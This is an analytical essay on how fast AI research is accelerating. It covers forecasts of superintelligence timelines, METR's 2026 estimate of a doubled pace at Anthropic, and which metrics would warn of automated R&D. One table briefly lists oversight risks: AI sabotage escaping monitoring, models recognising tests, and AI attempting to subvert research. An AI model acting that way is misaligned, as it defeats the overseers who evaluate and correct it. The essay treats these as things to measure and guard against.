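Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast the time from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence in three steps. For each step, they estimated how long people would need without AI help or extra computing power, then how much AI would speed up the work. They assumed the superhuman coder would arrive in March 2027.

| Step | Years for people alone (median) | Speed-up from AI during the step | Calendar time between median dates |
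|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| To superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

The medians add up to 118 years of human work in about 13 months. Those are years of work by a fixed staff with fixed computing power, on problems that keep getting harder, so the forecast is closer to the others than the 118-year figure suggests. By Davidson and Houlden's rough conversion, the whole forecast amounts to ten years of progress at the recent pace. Their own model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

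The range around the one-year median is so wide that the median is a poor guide to how fast events would move. The 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100, because the last step alone could take people anywhere from 2.4 years to a million years.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced this method with a model that includes growth in computing power and estimates how fast AI improves at research taste. In the old model, each doubling of AI's speed-up to research took about 30% less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, with better taste as the only source of progress, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model.

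With Eli Lifland's settings, the new model gives a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year, and 43% within three. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and automating the wider economy. Some simulated intelligence explosions last only months, while others stall and need more computing power to reach superintelligence. The group has since made the model simulate training runs, which lowers its estimated chance of a very fast transition.

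An early start and a fast rise also tend to go together in the model. Among simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the old model did, about twice the share among all simulations. But Daniel Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right, because if automation arrives late, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the rise extremely fast.

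### Fifteen months, then three

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies whether rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development, and uses one calibrated path to represent full-speed progress. Capability is measured on an index from 0, for an Automated Coder, to 1, for AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The index takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and about three more to reach 1, for a total of 18 months.

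By the same equations, the four quarters of the index take about 11, 4, 2 and 1 months. The path gets steeper because research becomes ten times as productive from the start of the index to the end, and the research capacity of the growing stock of chips doubles every year. Progress is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start.

Gan describes the numbers in this illustrative path as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the tenfold gain in research productivity is an assumption. The index's scale is also arbitrary, and a different scale would put the halfway point on a different date.

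Still, the path shows that the early pace can be misleading. Gan also considers a rise that takes 36 months in total. With the same growth in productivity and research capacity, the first half would take about 32 months and the second about 4. Doubling the total time would add only about one month to the second half, which is the most dangerous part.

### The sceptics' numbers

Forecasts of the fastest possible rise have become less extreme. Davidson and Houlden report that in 2014 Nick Bostrom thought AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and that Yudkowsky had even allowed for seconds. They forecast a slower rise, and think that sustaining a thirtyfold pace of progress for a year would need a major new way of building AI.

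Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were much more sceptical in 2025, doubting that a software explosion could produce more than a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so that gain would equal roughly one year of overall progress. If it happened in a month, the rise would be sharp, but far smaller than the thousandfold gain that Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not.

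Other sceptical arguments limit the pace of progress instead of the total. Critics at Epoch AI used manufacturing data to set a sixfold ceiling on the speed-up, but even under that ceiling a company could fit six years of software progress, or three years of overall progress, into one year. A sceptic can therefore doubt an endless explosion and still expect a speed-up that most institutions would struggle to handle. The argument that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra experiments is more reassuring, because if it is right, even the first speed-up would be small.

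### A jump, a kink or a steep rise

The initial speed-up in Davidson and Houlden's main model is a kink, a sudden change in slope. Ord's plain tenfold speed-up is also a kink if it begins at once. Either becomes a steep rise if companies automate research gradually. There is also a steep rise in Ord's second phase, caused by the feedback loop, and in Chan and colleagues' calculation, both forecasts from the AI Futures Project's researchers, and Gan's path. Erdil and Barnett's position allows for a kink or a steep rise that soon fades.

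Only the discrete steps in Ord's model resemble true jumps. A minimum generation time can make these steps larger, because if generations can't get shorter, faster research produces a bigger gain in each one. Even so, the twenty-fourth step in the three-month example is worth only about 1.2 years of progress at the original pace, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

A steep rise gives people less warning than a kink of the same average speed, because the early months look manageable. Suppose a safety team needs three months to find and fix a problem. Capability would rise by about 4% of the index in the first three months of Gan's path, and by half of the index in the last three.

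## How much AI is speeding up AI research in 2026

Every forecast of the coming rise in research speed starts from an estimate of the current pace. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest any outsider has come to measuring it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of METR's method. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held around fifteen interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and records of AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

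### What METR found

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, plausibly 1.3 to 3 |
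| AECI trend since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI trend under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI trend with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI multiplies that pace by about 1.7. If the pace is instead 1.4 times what it was and AI caused half of the increase, AI multiplies the pace by less than 1.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late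 2025.

AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life". So if AI has roughly doubled the pace, it has done so mostly by making people faster.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a limit on computing power can be very hard to detect until research gets close to it. Anthropic also redacted the details of METR's bottleneck analysis.

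The redactions are a serious problem. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of withholding information that could accelerate other developers. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the headline figure is the judgement of most of the METR staff on the project, so anyone else has to take part of it on trust.

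There are reasons to place some trust in METR. It took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and it disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. It has also criticised Anthropic in public, for instance in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

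### A jump at Mythos or a lasting change of pace

Suppose two companies each gain 29 points on a capability index in a year, when both used to gain 15. The first gains 15 points at its usual pace and 14 from a single large improvement. The second gains points steadily at the faster rate. They end the year with the same score, but if nothing else changes, the first will gain 15 points the next year and the second will gain 29.

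*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a page of comments on LessWrong, puts Anthropic's recent AECI trend at about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9 gives an earlier pace of about 15 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, which was larger than the models before it, is the obvious candidate for a single large improvement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the unreleased models on METR's chart rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which capability jumped at Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. Anthropic had given an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card for one of its Haiku models, and adding the latest of the unreleased models raised it to 1.9.

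Progress may have both jumped and sped up, though. dprkay refitted the chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after an early version of Mythos appeared, to give researchers time to benefit from it. These are one commenter's fits to a few data points, but they suggest that part of the 1.9 figure comes from a jump that may not be repeated.

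The timing also makes it unlikely that Mythos caused the whole acceleration. The faster trend starts in October 2025, months before Anthropic's staff could have benefited much from the model. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that pace only recently.

Anthropic's Opus models have improved even faster than the overall trend, with scores rising by 34.8 points a year when Mythos is excluded. If that continued, they would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, whose scores rise by 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on the outputs of Mythos, a technique called distillation. If so, Opus's progress should slow as it closes the gap.

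Unreleased models help show the real trend, but analysts have to date all models the same way. Suppose a company releases each model three months after finishing it. If analysts date the old models by release and the newest by completion, a year's progress appears to take nine months, and the pace looks a third faster than it is.

### The same speed-up, arriving later

AI progress had already sped up once before AI could do much research, around the time companies began to train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the pace almost doubled from April 2024.

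*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's page of comments begun in 2024, breaks this trend down by company. The acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, while Anthropic's models showed none. Anthropic's pace then roughly doubled in late 2025, a change visible even in public scores. If AI assistance caused this second acceleration, it is odd that the whole frontier didn't speed up twice. Each company's pace doubled once, so Anthropic may have had the same speed-up from reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

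This would also help explain why METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes every developer, because the comparison period would already contain OpenAI's faster progress. A late gain from reinforcement learning should leave Anthropic on a new straight trend line, whereas a strengthening feedback loop should keep bending the line upwards.

METR has seen evidence about the causes that nostalgebraist hasn't, and still puts AI's share at about 80%. But the people at Anthropic don't all agree. dprkay points out that one researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted. Two of the eleven quoted researchers cited hiring, and both ranked it among their top two causes. The evidence that Anthropic's pace doubled is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI caused most of the increase.

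Larger training runs could explain a jump at Mythos without explaining the faster progress since. METR's confident statement is about growth in training compute, and dprkay wasn't sure whether it also rules out a jump from one unusually large model. If Mythos used more compute than the company's usual trend, some of the gain would disappear as later models returned to that trend.

### When the benchmarks run out

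METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models already score close to the maximum. Saturation can hide progress. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. If capability rises in equal steps, the scores might be 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%, so the gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 3.

Gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, would shrink as scores approached 100% even if AI research were as productive as ever. An analyst who divided those gains by the growing number of researchers, or by growing compute, would find steeply diminishing returns, but mostly because the scores have a maximum. A test for diminishing returns would have to convert the scores to a scale without a maximum, or use harder exams.

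An index that combines many benchmarks avoids most of this, as long as some of them are still hard. When most are saturated, the top models' scores depend on the few that aren't, so errors grow and tuning to those few tests matters more. dprkay also suspects that the index tends to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

Revenue doesn't depend on benchmarks. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Total growth can speed up in this way even if neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's does, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total.

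### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work much more. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Cotra estimates the uplift in three steps.

Cotra splits progress into training compute and better methods. Training compute isn't growing any faster than before, so better methods must account for the whole acceleration. By Ho and colleagues' figures, better methods supplied about 54% of past progress, so they would have to advance almost three times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

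Next, she assumes a Cobb–Douglas production function in which research labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute stays on its old path, making research 2 to 3 times as productive takes 4 to 9 times the labour.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the uplift needed after several months is perhaps ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times with the company's internal models.

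A tenfold uplift in this sense speeds up research much more than having ten times as many staff would, because people in a bigger team duplicate each other's work and wait for one another. Cotra compares it to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

We can test the assumption about compute with the production function from the earlier discussion of bottlenecks. The table shows the uplift needed to make research 2.5 times as productive if labour and compute have equal weights.

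| Elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4 times |
| 1 (Cotra's assumption) | 6.3 times |
| 0.83 | 7.7 times |
| 0.71 | 11 times |
| 0.5 | Impossible, because research can at most double |

If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, compute can't be as strict a limit as the last row implies. Tom Davidson similarly concludes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the result rules out the strong bottlenecks some economists have endorsed. It provides little evidence about the milder limits that he always found more plausible. The uplift needed at $\sigma = 1$ also depends on the weights, rising from 6.3 to about 16 if labour counts for one third, in line with companies' research spending, instead of half.

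Cotra's allowance for diminishing returns is harder to pin down. One way to estimate it is to assume that methods used to become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues do, and that they now advance 2.5 times as fast. The uplift needed to keep this up depends on the returns to research, $r$, and on how long the fast progress has lasted:

| Time at the faster pace | Uplift needed if $r = 1$ | Uplift needed if $r = 1.9$ |
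|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 times | 6 times |
| 3 months | 14 times | 10 times |
| 6 months | 33 times | 15 times |
| 12 months | 170 times | 35 times |

Nobody reports an uplift anywhere near 170. If returns are close to 1, AI labour can't have kept methods advancing this fast since October 2025. Either AI labour became the main cause only in the last few months, or the acceleration was smaller than METR thinks, or something else was making research easier. METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025 fits the first explanation, as does dprkay's guess that the full doubling is recent. Cotra's figure of ten is about right if the faster pace has lasted a quarter of a year and returns are high, and too low otherwise.

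### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra expects the acceleration to compound, and writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz, also extrapolating naively, says that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's automation figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

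Uplift has to keep growing quickly to sustain faster progress. On the assumptions in the table, with $r = 1$, it must more than double every three months to hold the pace at twice its old level. If uplift stayed at ten, progress would slow towards its old rate. With $r = 1.9$, uplift must still grow by about half each quarter. A tenfold uplift today therefore doesn't by itself imply further acceleration, and forecasters have to explain why uplift will grow faster than the difficulty of research.

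AI progress may well have reached the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. If staff went from a fourfold uplift with Opus 4.8 to a twelvefold one with models no more than eight points better, each point raised the uplift by about 15% or more, which meets the threshold set by Cunningham and colleagues. But the two figures come from different informal reports, and staff may have used the word "uplift" differently. Compute could also become a tighter limit as labour grows relative to chips, and the speed-up that METR measured covers well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to automate.

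Davidson made a large update towards full automation coming soon, because AI is both better at research and improving faster than he had realised. He made only a moderate update towards an intelligence explosion. AI progress has increased research labour by much more than he expected, but a shortage of compute could still limit how much research that labour produces, especially if the benefits of many of the best methods appear only in ever larger training runs.

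Davidson adds that if reinforcement learning drove the speed-up, rather than AI labour, research must have yielded more for the same effort than people thought, which also strengthens the feedback loop. He concludes that it "could go either way", but he thinks full automation would make progress two or three times faster even without an explosion, and that society couldn't handle even that.

### Eight times as much code

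Favaro and Clark reported in *When AI builds itself* that in the second quarter of 2026 each Anthropic engineer was producing about eight times as much code as before. This number is much firmer than any survey estimate, but it measures the part of the job that AI helps with most.

If an engineer used to spend half her time on coding, and each piece of code still needed as much planning and review as before, she could at most double her output. An eightfold increase therefore means people now spend much less time planning and reviewing each line. AI may have sped up that work too, people may be reviewing less carefully, or they may be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before, such as longer programs and tests of less promising ideas.

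Extra experiments are useful, but usually less so than the ones researchers would have chosen anyway. If the value of a batch of experiments grows with the square root of their number, eight times as many are worth only 2.8 times as much. The code figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the uplift at that time. An uplift of ten by November is still possible, but only if AI's help with the rest of research has improved a great deal since the spring.

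### What trials and surveys add

METR's randomised trial from February to June 2025 found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. It also showed that people can badly overestimate how much AI helps them, but the tools it tested are now well over a year old.

METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The trial therefore missed the people who rely on AI most, so it probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR takes the new data to mean that more recent models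 do speed developers up, probably by more than the raw figures show.

With no clean trial of current tools, most of the evidence on uplift comes from estimates:

| Period | Whose work, and who estimated it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Open-source developers, METR's trial | 20% slower |
| Late 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic, self-reported | Median 2 times, mean over 3 |
| Early 2026 | Research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, outside estimate | 1.4 rising to 1.6 times |
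| Mid-2026 | Anthropic's staff, self-reported | About 4 times |
| August 2026 | Engineers' coding, Kokotajlo's estimate | 2 times |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's staff with internal models, self-reported | About 12 times |

The late 2025 figures come from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. *wunan's Shortform* calls them inflated, citing METR's first trial. The outside estimate for early 2026 is from *My picture of the present in AI*, written just before Anthropic announced Mythos.

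METR (2026) was equally doubtful about a staff survey when it reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from models at the time was very low.

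Self-reports seem to be about twice as high as outside estimates for similar periods, although the two don't measure quite the same work. Halving the latest self-reported figure gives a sixfold uplift. Under Cotra's production function, that would make research about 2.4 times as productive and overall progress about 1.8 times as fast, before accounting for problems getting harder. METR's estimate of a doubled pace therefore doesn't depend on accepting the staff's reports without adjustment. However, diminishing returns would reduce the speedup, and a sixfold uplift couldn't sustain it for long.

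### OpenAI and Google

If AI is doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, its closest rivals should show a similar speedup. OpenAI has published more detail about its research than Anthropic has. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI expected overall progress to grow more slowly than either measure. People still set priorities and judged results.

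OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, covers the inputs, process and outputs of its research, including its own version of the ECI. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, argues that it should make people doubt METR's conclusion. According to the post, researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July and lines of code per contributor suggested an eightfold gain, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so Grendel1209 would expect a large effect at OpenAI too if AI had doubled Anthropic's pace.

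One would expect this flat line if the supply of chips limits the number of experiments. Research could still have sped up, because AI could help people choose better experiments, stop bad ones early or run larger ones. *TasteVal* found that good judgement can replace a fair amount of compute on small problems. But the data fit the sceptics' view that labour is becoming abundant faster than it is becoming useful. They also show again that little can be inferred from the amount of code.

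The cost of this AI labour may also become a limit. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. Even if the true cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, the spending would become hard to sustain after a few more doublings. Cheaper models would delay that, perhaps by a few months.

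There is less evidence from Google, and it concerns what AI can do in real work, not how fast research is moving. Naam compared a time horizon extrapolated from benchmarks with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's November publication. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that AI systems could reliably do tasks of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

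Naam's critics have replied that the ECI may be the wrong basis for the comparison, that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead. Impossible tasks would matter at an 80% threshold, since no AI can reach it if more than one request in five is impossible. Short horizons are also compatible with a useful speed-up, because a researcher can hand over dozens of 12-minute tasks in a day. But she still has to check the results and decide what to ask for next, so an uplift of ten or twelve is harder to believe for OpenAI and Google than for Anthropic, where the evidence that could settle the matter is redacted.

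## Which measurements would give early warning

A measurement gives early warning only if it arrives before most of the change has happened. METR dates Anthropic's faster progress from October 2025, but it published its estimate in November 2026. If METR's trend is right, Anthropic's models progressed about as much in those thirteen months as they would have in two years at the old pace.

### How much happens between two checks

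If a company tests its models for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, multiplying the interval by the acceleration factor gives how long the progress between two tests would have taken at the old pace.

| Acceleration factor | Old-pace progress in six months | Interval that limits it to six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 months |
| 10 | 5 years | 18 days |

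The speed-up factor here is the average over the whole interval, which nobody knows at the start. If the pace climbs at a steady percentage rate from two to four times the old one over six months, the models make as much progress as they would have made in about 17 months at the old pace. If the pace had stayed at twice the old one, the figure would be 12 months.

Testing and publication take time too. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and at ten times the old pace, progress that used to take two years would happen during a visit of that length. At the same pace, a company that kept its best model private for six months would hide what used to be five years of progress from outsiders. Legal reporting deadlines are also set in calendar time, so more progress happens before each one as research speeds up.

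### Checks spaced by progress instead of by date

A company can avoid this problem by testing again whenever effective compute has grown by a fixed factor. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the interval to six months. The interval was the weak part of the rule, because automated research could fit years of fine-tuning gains into six months.

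By Ho and colleagues' estimates, effective compute grows about 27-fold a year, so a fourfold rise takes five months. If methods advanced ten times as fast while training compute stayed on its old path, the same rise would take 26 days. Tests run at each fourfold rise would then come closer together, even if nobody had noticed the acceleration.

But the company has to know its effective compute, which depends partly on algorithmic efficiency, and that is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of its growth for the whole training process, 3.5-fold a year and tenfold a year. While training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the disagreement is tolerable, since effective compute rises fourfold in 6 months on the low estimate and 4.4 months on the high one. If training compute stopped growing and all progress came from better methods, the same rise would take 13 months on the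 low estimate and 7 on the high one. A company that then relied on the low estimate when the high one was right would let effective compute grow 13-fold between tests. The rule is therefore least reliable when software alone drives progress, which is when people most need it.

The answer can also depend on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues note that Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design in one set of small runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company that switched designs would count one fourfold rise in efficiency at the smaller size and two at the larger.

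Spacing tests by measured capability avoids this difficulty. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a fourfold rise in effective compute corresponds to a gain of about nine points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic used to gain nine points in about seven months and now takes less than four. It could run cheap automatic benchmarks on every internal version of a model and start the slow, expensive tests once the score had risen by nine points.

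This works only while the benchmarks are hard enough. wunan pointed out that Anthropic had described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturation, and that these tests did little to rule out an imminent acceleration. If saturation flattens the index, it will trigger the next test too late. The safest rule would require a test whenever effective compute, index points or time since the last test reached a set threshold.

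### Measurements that lead and measurements that lag

A company also needs to know whether acceleration is coming. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics, which fall into four groups according to when they would change.

| When they change | Metrics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before companies hand work to AI | Scores on tests of AI research; trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
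| As companies hand it over | How compute divides between uses; what AI may do without approval; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; staff estimates of uplift | Heavy use of AI doesn't prove that it helps |
| After research has changed | Compute needed to reach a fixed score; number of researchers and spread of their performance; compute's share of research spending | Other causes can move them too |
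| When human oversight weakens | Tests of whether monitoring catches sabotage; tests for misaligned behaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research | Models may recognise a test, and some failures go unnoticed |

Tests can give early warning because an AI system can usually do a task before a company trusts it to do that task in practice. Toner and colleagues rank research tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and having ideas to setting strategy. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. *TasteVal* and the open-ended projects that Kirgis and colleagues ran have since begun to fill that gap. But Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the highest levels may come only shortly before full automation.

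Trials with mixed teams could give a clearer sign. If AI systems alone do as well as people and AI together, people no longer add anything to that kind of task. Such trials are slow and expensive, and METR has already had trouble finding developers willing to work without AI.

Records of how companies use AI lag behind its ability to do the work, but they can still change before the models improve. An experiment that an AI system runs today improves a model that the company finishes months later. A sharp rise in the compute that runs AI for the company's own staff could therefore give warning about one development cycle ahead, though the warning time would shrink as the cycle got shorter. Comparing this internal compute with the compute that serves customers helps to separate automation from ordinary growth.

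More AI labour doesn't always mean more progress. Toner and colleagues suggest two measures closer to the research itself: the compute used for experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed, and the share of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. Both require judging who did what, but they are harder to inflate than lines of code.

The number of researchers a company employs gives almost no warning. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable as AI takes over the tasks around it, so a company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without people. Compute's share of spending is easy to report, but it also rises when a company pays for a larger training run.

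Most of these metrics could also miss the most important change. Chan and colleagues describe a company that has automated nearly everything but still waits for people to set the direction of research. Automating that last task could speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics. Hours of human work per finished project would be a better measure than AI's share of the work, because those hours halve when AI's share rises from 98% to 99%.

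The oversight metrics help show whether people are keeping up with acceleration, but they don't predict it. Chan and colleagues would be especially worried if AI played a larger part in major decisions while the defects in its work increased. They also want companies to report tests and surveys separately for safety research and capability research.

### What economists and Ord want companies to report

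Cunningham and colleagues also list the measurements they want, meant to show whether the feedback loop is strong enough to sustain itself. The biggest gaps are in measuring how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI systems, and how much AI contributes directly to research.

Spending shares matter because the growth of research effort is a weighted average:

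$$g_R = \sum_i S_i\, g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the growth rate of each input and $S_i$ is its share of research spending. Suppose the compute that runs AI researchers grows a hundredfold. Total research effort rises by about 5% if that compute averages 1% of spending over the period, and by a factor of 2.5 if it averages 20%. OpenAI has reported roughly such a hundredfold rise, but Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on this compute's share of any company's research spending.

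They also ask for the training compute of models since 2024, efficiency measured at several scales, and staff numbers split by seniority and type of work. They want a randomised trial of what a slightly better model adds, because their threshold for self-sustaining acceleration depends on the benefit of one more index point, while most existing studies compare work with AI to work without it.

Cunningham and colleagues say that "arguably the most important empirical exercise" is to estimate the loop's strength, track it and extrapolate when it will cross the threshold. If a company found that one more point raised research productivity by 9% for one model, 11% for the next and 13% for the one after, it could expect to reach the 15% threshold with its next model, perhaps only a few months later. Since the threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 31%, the company would do better to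 watch the trend than to wait for a particular number.

Ord suggests that governments require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for post-training by reinforcement learning. Reporting these times takes little more than a record of dates, so it doesn't require a scale for measuring capability. If the generation time fell from six months to three and then to six weeks, outsiders would know that the loop was moving towards machine speed.

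Generation times are useful mainly alongside the gain in capability per generation, since progress can accelerate even when generation times stay the same. More chips can also shorten a training run without any help from AI. But inspectors could at least use generation times to tell when their checks were too infrequent. If they checked every six months and a new generation arrived every two months, three generations would arrive between checks.

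### What measurements can't establish

Ord proves that even perfect measurements of returns over a finite stretch can't confirm or rule out a runaway intelligence explosion without strong assumptions about what happens afterwards. Two feedback loops could behave identically for ten doublings of capability, after which one runs short of data and the other finds a method that makes it stronger. A loop that looks weak now could also strengthen enough later to compensate.

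Ord still treats returns above 1 as some evidence for a runaway and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He would also look at how returns have been changing, and how far and how quickly generation times could fall.

Measurement error matters most near the threshold. Suppose an analyst is studying the earlier Jones-style examples with a fixed stock of chips, $\lambda = 0.6$ and a first doubling of 12 months. Because her measurements are rough, she accepts that progress is accelerating only when 12 months is at least 40% longer than the latest doubling time.

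| Returns to research, $r$ | When she accepts it | Time left until the model's infinite date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | After 2.5 years | Almost 3 years |
| 1.2 | After 5 years | About 10 years |

The weak loop is harder to detect, but it also leaves more time to respond. That is only partly reassuring, because the example keeps $r$ constant. If AI kept taking over more of the research, a weak loop could become a strong one before she had five years of data. This is also a reason to take seriously Burtsev's claim that a loop can amplify improvements before anyone sees progress accelerate.

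Others rely more directly on changes in the slope of a capability index. Mowshowitz, for example, extrapolates METR's result to a date for full recursive self-improvement. Ord's argument doesn't rule out a short forecast of this kind, but it means we can't use the slope to say confidently where the loop will end. The slope is enough to decide how often to test, because we can calculate the interval using only the current pace and some allowance for further acceleration.

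A change in the slope shows up late, though. If Anthropic's scores typically fell within three points of the trend, an increase from 15 to 29 points a year would take about five months to put scores six points above the old trend. Distinguishing a lasting change of pace from a single jump would require scores from several more models.

More data may not settle the argument between experts. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could both explain away contrary evidence. For example, when AI systems struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, one side could blame limited intelligence and the other could blame the software tools. Forecasters could reduce this problem by writing down in advance which results would change their minds.

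### What outsiders can't see

Outsiders can estimate headcount from professional profiles, compute from spending, and commercial progress from revenue, as Todd did. But a model that a company uses only for its own research generates no revenue. Toner and colleagues worry that research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems operate outside the company.

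Companies' published reports give the public only part of the evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't inspect, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Brinsa writes that in August, Anthropic said in the public version of a report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but acknowledged in the private version that it might have.

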